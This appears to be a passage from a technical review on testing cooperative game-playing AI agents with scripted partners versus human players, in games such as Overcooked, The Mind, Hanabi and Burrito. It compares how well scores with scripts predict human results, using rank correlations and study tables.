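The agents were within four points of each other with hard-coded partners, and some varied by more than that between training runs. Adaptive partners widened the spread to almost 15 points, and the agent that had ranked second came last. The *ConventionPlay* agent heads for the most valuable landmark first, watches whether its partner follows, and then tries the next. If the partner won't change course, the agent follows it.

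Tests with adaptive partners did not always reveal more than tests with hard-coded ones. When all the landmarks were worth the same, every agent scored at least 96 per cent with both kinds of partner. In a simpler game of matching actions with unequal payoffs, *ConventionPlay* was already clearly ahead with hard-coded partners, at 60 per cent against 48 for the next best. Sriraman and colleagues tested no people, and their adaptive partners only switch between conventions they already know, whereas a person could also learn a new one.

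Scripts are a good starting point for training such partners. Two adaptive agents that learn together tend to develop private signals. In the salad kitchen, agents always succeeded with the partner they had trained with, but they succeeded in only 19 per cent of games with partners from other training runs. An adaptive partner that trains with scripts has less opportunity to develop private signals, because the scripts contain none and can't learn any.

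An author can also write adaptation into a script, for instance by weakening a preference whenever the ego agent works against it. The onion-loving cook in the earlier example left a finished soup waiting and went for an onion 67 per cent of the time. Suppose its preference loses 30 per cent of its strength each time the ego agent fills a pot before the cook gets there. The cook would then choose the onion in that situation 42 per cent of the time after this had happened twice, and 30 per cent after four times. The rule is easy to add, but the 30 per cent loss is a guess. Some people might give up their favourite job at once and others never, and only recordings of people with uncooperative partners can show how common each response is.

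Preference-trained partners don't solve this problem by themselves, since Yu and colleagues' lemma covers only policies that stay fixed.

### Timing

Most scripts act as soon as they can, or after a set delay. People pause for different lengths of time, and their partners draw conclusions from those pauses. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, November 2026) isolates this effect with The Mind, a card game in which timing is the only signal.

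Two players receive cards numbered from 1 to 100, one each on the first level and ten each on the tenth. Together they have to play all the cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. Someone whose lowest card is 12 will usually play it quickly, while someone whose lowest is 80 will wait to see whether the partner has anything lower. If a player plays a card while the partner still holds a lower one, that counts as an error, and the game plays the lower card automatically.

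Yang and colleagues wrote three kinds of partner:

- The *linear* partner waits $\tau(a-c)$ seconds, where $a$ is its lowest card, $c$ is the last card played and $\tau$ is its tempo, initially 0.5 seconds per unit.
- The *Bayesian* partner treats the other player's silence as evidence and plays once it is 85 per cent confident of holding the lower card. It assumes that a waiting player becomes more likely to act as time passes.
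- The *random* partner decides each second whether to play, with even odds.

At the start of the first level, a linear partner holding a 30 waits 15 seconds. Under the study's formulas, a Bayesian partner holding the same card plays after about seven seconds, because by then the other player would probably have played a low card if they had one.

The linear and Bayesian partners each had a second version that calibrated its tempo. After every card, it combined its old tempo with the one it had just observed:

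$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,\tau_{\text{old}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{seconds since the previous card}}{\text{gap between the two cards}}.$$

If a person takes 20 seconds to play a card 20 higher than the last, the partner's tempo rises from 0.5 to 0.65. A linear partner would then wait 13 seconds instead of 10 over a gap of 20.

The 150 participants each played one game, 30 with each of the five partners. They generally balanced speed and accuracy best with the Bayesian partners. They also seemed to change their approach to suit the partner. A model that waits about equally long before every card best described most people's play with the random partner and the uncalibrated linear partner. A Bayesian model fitted best with the other three.

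People made fewer errors as the game went on. With the calibrating linear partner, their error rate fell from 18.8 per cent in the first third of their cards to 12.6 per cent in the last third. With the calibrating Bayesian partner, it fell from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent. The partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so their calibration doesn't account for people's improvement.

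The number of cards also grows from level to level, which could affect the error rate. The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hands provide a rough check. Its error rate with the linear partner barely changed, from 9.5 to 9.4 per cent, which supports the view that people were learning. With the Bayesian partner, its error rate fell from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent, so changes in the levels could explain much of the human improvement with that partner.

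Some participants also tried to influence their partner. One reported pausing between cards to slow it down. Pausing can slow a calibrating partner, but an uncalibrated one keeps its tempo however long the person waits.

A similar gap affects tests in other games. A scripted cook that never hesitates gives the ego agent no pauses to interpret, so the test can't separate agents that notice hesitation from agents that ignore it. Calibration takes only one more rule, but choosing the rule's numbers requires human participants. Yang and colleagues set theirs after a pilot study. They didn't pair people with each other, so they can't say how two people would settle on a tempo. Timing may also matter less in games that offer other signals.

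When such data is collected online, a player can't tell a partner's hesitation from a slow connection. The software in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* can run the game in each player's browser, so a player's own key presses take effect at once. It predicts the other player's next action, by default a repeat of the last one, and corrects the game when the real action arrives. A partner's sudden stop may therefore appear slightly late.

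### Movement and speed

Players in Yu and colleagues' study said the most annoying thing about Coordination Ring was getting blocked. The two cooks have to agree briefly on a direction to move around the ring. Only Yu and colleagues' own agent made way for people. Two of the four agents tended to take a plate as soon as a pot was full and wait beside it. They didn't move aside when a person needed to pass, and they didn't take the other way round when someone blocked their path to the dishes.

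The usual scripted remedies can hide this fault. A script that moves at random when stuck will eventually free both cooks, so the ego agent's failure to yield wastes only a few timesteps. A script that always steps aside hides it completely. A more realistic script could give way to a cook carrying soup, keep to an agreed direction for the rest of the lap, and refuse to yield after yielding twice in a row. Recordings could show how often people yield and to whom. Even then, the score would measure lost timesteps but not irritation.

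Making way isn't the only thing people care about, however. In this kitchen, participants ranked another agent above the one that stepped aside.

Yu and colleagues slowed their agents down because speed affects how much work is left for a person. But a slower agent can also do less while a soup cooks. During the 20 timesteps of cooking, an agent at full speed can take 20 actions, which is often enough to fetch a dish. At Yu and colleagues' speed of one action every eight timesteps, it can take only two or three. If the cooking time stays the same, an agent that waits for the soup to start before going for a dish may do well in a full-speed test with scripts but be late in every slowed game with a person. The evaluator can avoid this mismatch by using the same delay in both tests. Limits on perception and reaction time, like those Simmons and colleagues used, would make the script's own delays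 more lifelike.

### Opinion

People enjoy some partners more than others, even when the scores are the same, whereas a scripted cook will play with any agent for as long as the evaluator wants. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) studied one reason people prefer some partners, control over what the partner does.

One study trained an Overcooked agent to follow settings that encourage or discourage particular jobs. In a first experiment, 59 people compared an ordinary self-play agent with the new agent, whose settings were all neutral. Teams with the new agent delivered more soups in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. Because people's preferences matched the scores, the experiment couldn't show whether anything else affected those preferences.

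The second experiment separated the two. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with each of three versions of the agent. They could choose the settings of one version, see but not change the settings of another, and neither see nor change the settings of the third. After every round, they rated the partner on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each factor raised the ratings when the others stayed the same.

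| Factor | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings instead of hidden ones | 1.76 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Chosen settings instead of hidden ones | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more soup delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

People rated the partner as more predictable when they could see its settings, but seeing them had no clear effect on ratings of effectiveness or enjoyment. Choosing the settings raised those two ratings by slightly more than an extra soup did. All three ratings fell when the partner seemed to depart from its settings, and the ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment fell further if the person had chosen those settings.

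For a tenth round, most participants chose to play with the version they could control. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings had earned equal or better scores on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value predictability over score. But each person had tried at most three combinations of settings in a kitchen, so many may not have known which scored best. Some may also have wanted a job to themselves.

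An evaluator who ranks agents only by their scores with scripts will miss such preferences. Yu and colleagues also found that players in Asymmetric Advantages strongly preferred one of four agents, although all four scored about equally with people. A script could partly help by asking the ego agent to do something, such as handle the deliveries, and counting how often the agent complies. It can't show how much a person would mind a refusal. The evaluator could combine refusals, collisions and wasted work into a measure of annoyance, but the weights would have to come from people's ratings.

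### What more rules can repair

For each omission, a script's author can write rules for some of the missing behaviour. The rest depends on recordings of people or on asking them.

| Omission | What rules can add | What recordings can supply | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Preferences that weaken, conventions to switch between | How quickly people change, and how many never do | Whether the agent seems to adapt to them |
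| Timing | A tempo that follows the partner's | How long people pause, and in which situations | Whether a pause seems meaningful |
| Movement | Ways of yielding and of settling on a direction | How often people yield | How annoying it is to be blocked |
| Speed | Delays between actions | How much speed varies between people | How much work they want left for them |
| Opinion | Requests that the agent can follow or ignore | Which partner people choose to play with again | Trust and enjoyment |

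Adding more rules to a script doesn't always improve it. A script that adapts well can make up for the ego agent's faults, as the Bayesian partner in Wang and colleagues' kitchens did. Adaptation also makes the best possible score harder to estimate, because the ideal teammate has to consider how its actions will change the script's later behaviour.

An evaluator can therefore test each agent with both the fixed script and the adaptive one and compare the normalised returns. An agent that does well only with the fixed script may have learned to follow but not to lead. If an agent does well only with the adaptive script, the script is probably doing most of the adapting.

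## Testing whether scores with scripts predict scores with people

Fixed and adaptive scripts can rank the same agents differently, and only games with people can show which ranking to trust. The predictive validity of a set of scripts is how well results with the scripts predict results with people. Evaluators can mean any of three claims by it:

- **Fault:** an agent that fails with a script in a particular way fails in the same way with people.
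- **Ranking:** agents that score higher with the scripts also score higher with people.
- **Size:** a lead of a given size with the scripts means a lead of a predictable size with people.

A script can expose a real fault in an agent without predicting how agents will rank with people or how much their scores will differ, because people may rarely create the situation that triggers the fault. Predicting the size of the differences is harder than predicting the ranking, because scripts that get the sizes right must also rank the agents correctly.

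### How to test each claim

To test the fault claim, the evaluator writes down the situation, the failure and what to count before looking at any games with people. In Distant Tomato, the situation is a pot that contains one or two tomatoes, and the failure is adding an onion to it. The evaluator then counts how often people create this situation and how often the agent fails in it. An agent that passed the test with the script should play with people too. If it makes the same mistake just as often, the script has not predicted anything. The cost of a fault is roughly

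$$\text{points lost per game} = \text{situations per game} \times P(\text{failure}) \times \text{points lost per failure}.$$

A script that creates the situation all game long makes the first factor as large as it can be.

To test the ranking claim, the same agents have to play with scripts and with people, in the same kitchens and at the same speed. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation,

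$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of agents, however many games they play. Five agents can be ranked in 120 different orders. One matches the order found with people exactly, and four differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.90. If scores with scripts were unrelated to scores with people, the correlation would therefore be 0.90 or more in 5 cases out of 120. A two-sided test also counts equally strong negative correlations, which makes it 10 out of 120, or p = 0.083. With five agents, only a perfect match gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four, even a perfect match gives p = 0.083. The planned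 100-person study by Simmons and colleagues could do no better than this if it compared only the order of its four agent types. With ten agents, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough to meet the 0.05 threshold.

A very weak agent inflates the correlation, because every set of partners ranks it last. Agents that people score equally well with lower it, because their order with people is due to chance. The evaluator can estimate how much chance contributes by splitting the participants into two random halves and comparing the halves' rankings. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of $s$, the evaluator needs about $8s^2/\delta^2$ games with each agent for a true difference of $\delta$ points to be twice its standard error. The agents' scores with the scripts also have to differ, and in Biswas and colleagues' salad kitchen they were nearly the same.

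To test whether the size of an agent's lead with scripts predicts the size of its lead with people, the evaluator compares gaps between agents' scores instead of their ranks. A 10-point lead with scripts need not mean a 10-point lead with people, but the ratio between the two leads has to be stable across agents. The evaluator can estimate this ratio from some of the agents and check whether it predicts the gaps for the rest.

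### Four agents, their scripts and 60 people

The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested the same four agents with scripts and with 60 volunteers. One agent was trained by Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which uses a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions as partners. MEP and TrajDiv also use a pool, but reward its members for behaving differently from one another. HSP, the researchers' own method, adds preference-trained partners. Twelve volunteers played in each of five kitchens, and over 90 per cent of all the volunteers were new to Overcooked. After playing freely, each volunteer played six games with every agent, aiming for a high score.

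The clearest fault appeared in Distant Tomato, where FCP, MEP and TrajDiv all spoiled the tomato script's soups by adding onions. They averaged 15.6, 20.1 and 23.3 points with that script, while HSP averaged 277.9.

FCP, MEP and TrajDiv made the same mistake with people. They put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled tomato pot 0.37 to 0.41 times per game, compared with 0.21 for HSP. HSP correctly added a tomato to such a pot 1.41 times per game, and the others never did. Because these counts are per game, they don't show how often each agent failed when it had the chance. They still support the claim that faults seen with scripts also appear with people, because the agents that ignored the script's preference also ignored people's.

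The fault hardly affected scores with people. When people preferred onions, all four agents averaged between 325 and 344 points, and HSP came last over all the scored games in this kitchen. Part of the reason is that HSP spoiled only about 0.18 fewer pots per game than its rivals. A soup is worth 20 points, so the direct benefit was less than 4 points per game. Even if counting wasted time doubled the benefit to 8 points, scores varied by about 70 points from game to game. Detecting the difference would have taken about 600 games with each agent, and the study had 72.

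Helping someone cook the slower tomato soup may also lower the score, while an agent that keeps adding onions might push people back to the faster recipe. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and HSP's lower score could be due to chance. Even so, volunteers generally agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen.

The next table gives the average scores in all five kitchens. Each script score is an average over two scripts, and all scores are averages over both starting positions. The agents acted at about an eighth of their normal speed when playing with people, so scores with scripts and scores with people are not on the same scale. The last column is HSP's score minus the average of the other three.

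| Kitchen | Partners | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP | HSP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Scripts | 316.3 | 314.5 | 306.8 | 338.5 | 26 |
| | People | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | Scripts | 101.8 | 112.1 | 112.1 | 118.3 | 10 |
| | People | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 | 3 |
| Counter Circuit | Scripts | 60.4 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 93.0 | 26 |
| | People | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 | 34 |
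| Distant Tomato | Scripts | 96.8 | 100.3 | 94.1 | 256.3 | 159 |
| | People | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 | −10 |
| Many Orders | Scripts | 305.9 | 277.0 | 277.5 | 321.2 | 34 |
| | People | 316.9 | 320.6 | 323.6 | 382.5 | 62 |

#### Ranking

The rank correlations between scores with scripts and scores with people, from top to bottom, are 0.80, 0.32, 0.80, −0.40 and 0.40. With only four agents per kitchen, none is statistically significant. Rank correlations also treat a difference of a point or two the same as a large one.

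A fairer comparison uses only the pairs of agents whose scores with people clearly differ. Treating every game as independent, which is only roughly right, scores with people differ by more than twice the standard error in nine of the 30 pairs (six per kitchen). These are all six pairs in Counter Circuit and the three in Many Orders in which HSP beats another agent. Scores with the scripts rank eight of the nine pairs correctly. The exception is in Counter Circuit, where FCP beats TrajDiv with people but not with the scripts.

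This is weaker evidence than it seems. HSP wins six of the nine pairs and has the highest score with scripts in every kitchen, so anyone who assumed that the researchers' own method was best would also have predicted those six correctly. Scores with scripts correctly predicted two of the other three, one of them by a margin of 1.4 points.

In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Distant Tomato, the agents' scores with people did not clearly differ. Yu and colleagues say that all four agents had reached the highest possible scores in the first two. The result for Asymmetric Advantages is also uncertain because HSP and TrajDiv have identical published scores and standard deviations in one starting position, which may be a copying error.

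#### Size

With the scripts, HSP led by 26 points in both Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. With people, its lead disappeared in Asymmetric Advantages and grew to 34 points in Counter Circuit. In Distant Tomato, HSP led by 159 points with the scripts but trailed by 10 with people. No single ratio between leads with scripts and leads with people fits these results, so they contradict the claim that the size of one predicts the size of the other.

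People's behavior in each kitchen helps explain the mismatches. In Counter Circuit, the scripts tested passing onions across the counter, which people also did. With *Onion to Middle Counter*, a script left out of the table because it exists only for that kitchen, HSP averaged 148 points, against 111 for MEP and 109 for TrajDiv. HSP also passed onions across the counter most often when playing with people. In Many Orders, much of HSP's advantage with people probably came from the middle pot, where it collected 5.6 soups per game and the others collected between 1.3 and 2.0. No script was written specifically to test use of that pot, which may be why the scripts understated HSP's lead.

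#### Opinion and clones

HSP ranked first with the scripts in all five kitchens, which matched people's opinions better than it matched their scores. In the free-play stage, people preferred HSP to each of its rivals in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP above it. HSP had the highest score with people in only two kitchens. Because the top result with the scripts never varied, its match with people's opinions in four kitchens out of five is weak evidence that scripts can predict opinion.

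In the three onion-only kitchens, Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with the clones that Carroll and colleagues had trained on human play. The clones' rank correlations with people were 0.40 in Asymmetric Advantages, 0.80 in Coordination Ring and 0.80 in Counter Circuit. Only in Counter Circuit did people separate the agents clearly enough for a useful comparison with the scripts, and there the two kinds of partner made different mistakes:

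| Partners in Counter Circuit | Order of the agents, best first |
|---|---|
| People | HSP, MEP, FCP, TrajDiv |
| Scripts | HSP, MEP, TrajDiv, FCP |
| Clones | MEP, HSP, FCP, TrajDiv |

Averaging each agent's scores with scripts and with clones ranks the agents in exactly the same order as their scores with people. This result comes from an after-the-fact analysis of one kitchen, but it is a reason to try using both scripts and clones as partners in future studies.

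### Rank correlations in *ZSC-Eval*

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking claim for the preference-trained partners in their *ZSC-Eval* benchmark. They had 145 people play one game with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and in Counter Circuit. They then compared the human ranking of five agents with rankings from three kinds of program. The five agents were HSP, MEP, FCP, a self-play agent and COLE, whose training keeps expanding its pool of partners.

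The self-play agent ranked last with every kind of partner, including people. The table therefore shows both the published correlations and correlations recalculated without this agent.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring, all five | Without self-play agent | Counter Circuit, all five | Without self-play agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval*'s own | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clones | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
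| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Scripts are missing from this comparison, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse than the partners in the table.

Among the partners that Wang and colleagues tested, self-play agents look like the worst choice. In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first and HSP fourth with self-play partners, while HSP ranked first and COLE fourth with people. The two rankings are nearly opposite for the four competitive agents, although the published correlation of 0.10 suggests that they are unrelated.

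The evidence for *ZSC-Eval*'s own partners is encouraging but thin. Their ranking matched people's exactly in Counter Circuit (p = 0.017) and had a correlation of 0.90 with people's in Coordination Ring (p = 0.083, as calculated above). They did better than the clones in Counter Circuit only because the clones swapped HSP and MEP. In Coordination Ring, *ZSC-Eval*'s partners ranked HSP second, while people ranked it third. This could be because HSP trains with partners of a similar kind, but the clones also ranked it second, and they have no such connection with HSP.

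Agents' rankings with people are not perfectly stable either. Both this study and Yu and colleagues' tested HSP, MEP and FCP with people in these two kitchens. In both studies, people did best with MEP in Coordination Ring and with HSP in Counter Circuit, but the order of the other two agents differed between the studies in both kitchens. The people may not be the reason, because the two teams trained their agents separately and Yu and colleagues slowed theirs down. Still, if a second human study might not reproduce the first one's ranking, a perfect match between the rankings with programs and with people is probably partly luck.

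### Predicting people's ratings in Hanabi

Evaluators may also want to predict whether people will like working with an agent. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, researchers had scripted and trained Hanabi agents play 125 games in each pairing. Then 241 people each played four games with each of two agents from a set of eight and rated each agent's teamwork on a 35-point scale. Three of the eight followed hand-written rules, including one that made random legal moves.

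The table shows how strongly some of the measurements correlated with the ratings.

| Measurement | All eight agents | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average score with the other agents in the pool | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| How often it discards a card it should know is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Average score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |

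An agent's score with the rest of the pool is the measure closest to a test with stand-ins. Its correlation with the ratings nearly disappears when the random player is excluded. People rated that player poorly on average, and no agent could score well with it. Among the other seven agents, Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest pool scores but received low ratings. The highly rated agents trained by off-belief learning had lower pool scores.

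The correlations are low partly because people disagreed with each other. They were calculated from individual ratings instead of an average for each agent, so even a perfect measure of an agent's quality would not correlate perfectly with the ratings. However, the study's small p-values overstate how far the results generalise, because the about 480 ratings covered only eight agents. A new set of agents could give quite different correlations.

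Even scores with people correlated only weakly with the ratings. This fits the earlier finding by Siu and colleagues that people preferred SmartBot to an agent they scored about equally with. A set of scripts could therefore correctly rank agents by their scores with people and still fail to identify the agent people would choose.

The study gives better support for using scripted partners to find faults. Participants could press a button whenever the agent's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 per cent were for a card that the agent should have known was unplayable. Such plays made up about 1 per cent or less of an agent's moves in games without people. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13 per cent were for throwing away a card that the agent should have known was playable. An evaluator can count both mistakes in games with scripts and expect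 people to notice them, although the study did not check whether agents make them as often with scripts as with people.

### Preference-trained partners and 66 people

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, also compared rankings from programs and people. They used a cooking game called Burrito, in a version where each cook sees only the seven-by-seven area around them. The other cook is often out of sight. For each of four kitchens, the researchers chose 12 preference-trained partners by best-response diversity, as in *ZSC-Eval*. They tested seven agents with these partners and three of the seven with people:

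- GAMMA trains with partners generated by a model of recorded play between AI agents.
- GOAT also trains an adversary that looks for generated partners the agent does badly with.
- PIP, the researchers' own method, learns to predict where an unseen partner is and what it will do next.

Each of 66 participants played one two-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated each agent after its game and ranked all three at the end.

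| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with programs, Open | 163.3 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Score with programs, Hallway | 57.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Score with programs, Forced-Coord | 19.8 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| Score with programs, Ring | 48.5 | 77.3 | 125.8 |
| Score with people | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| Overall rating by participants, out of 7 | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

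PIP did best with both the programs and the people. GOAT scored higher than GAMMA with the programs in three of the four kitchens, matching the order of people's scores, but GAMMA scored slightly higher in Forced-Coord. GOAT's lead with people was only 15 points, while each agent's average had a standard error of 18 to 20, and people's ratings and first choices slightly favored GAMMA. The results with people are therefore too close to count either order as a successful or failed prediction.

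This supports the ranking claim for the best agent, though a random ranking of three agents would also put PIP first a third of the time. People did not play with the other four agents, so the results do not show whether the programs can identify poor agents. FCP, for example, scored 141.6 with the programs in Open, fairly close to GAMMA and GOAT, and might have done better with people than either of them did.

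The sizes of the leads matched only loosely. With people, PIP scored 29 per cent higher than GOAT. With the programs, its lead ranged from 27 per cent in Hallway to 63 per cent in Ring. GOAT's lead over GAMMA was 4 per cent with people but 59 per cent with the programs in Ring. An evaluator who tested the agents only in Ring would have expected GOAT to score much higher than GAMMA with people.

In two other studies from 2026, the method that won with programs also won with people. Zhang and colleagues' agent came first in cross-play, with cloned partners and with 73 people. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) reports that its method beat rival methods with unfamiliar self-play partners, with a clone and with people. The programs in both studies were trained partners rather than scripts. In both, as with PIP, the winner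 was the researchers' own method. Researchers have less reason to publish a method that wins with programs but loses with people, so published studies probably make programs look better at predicting the winner than they are.
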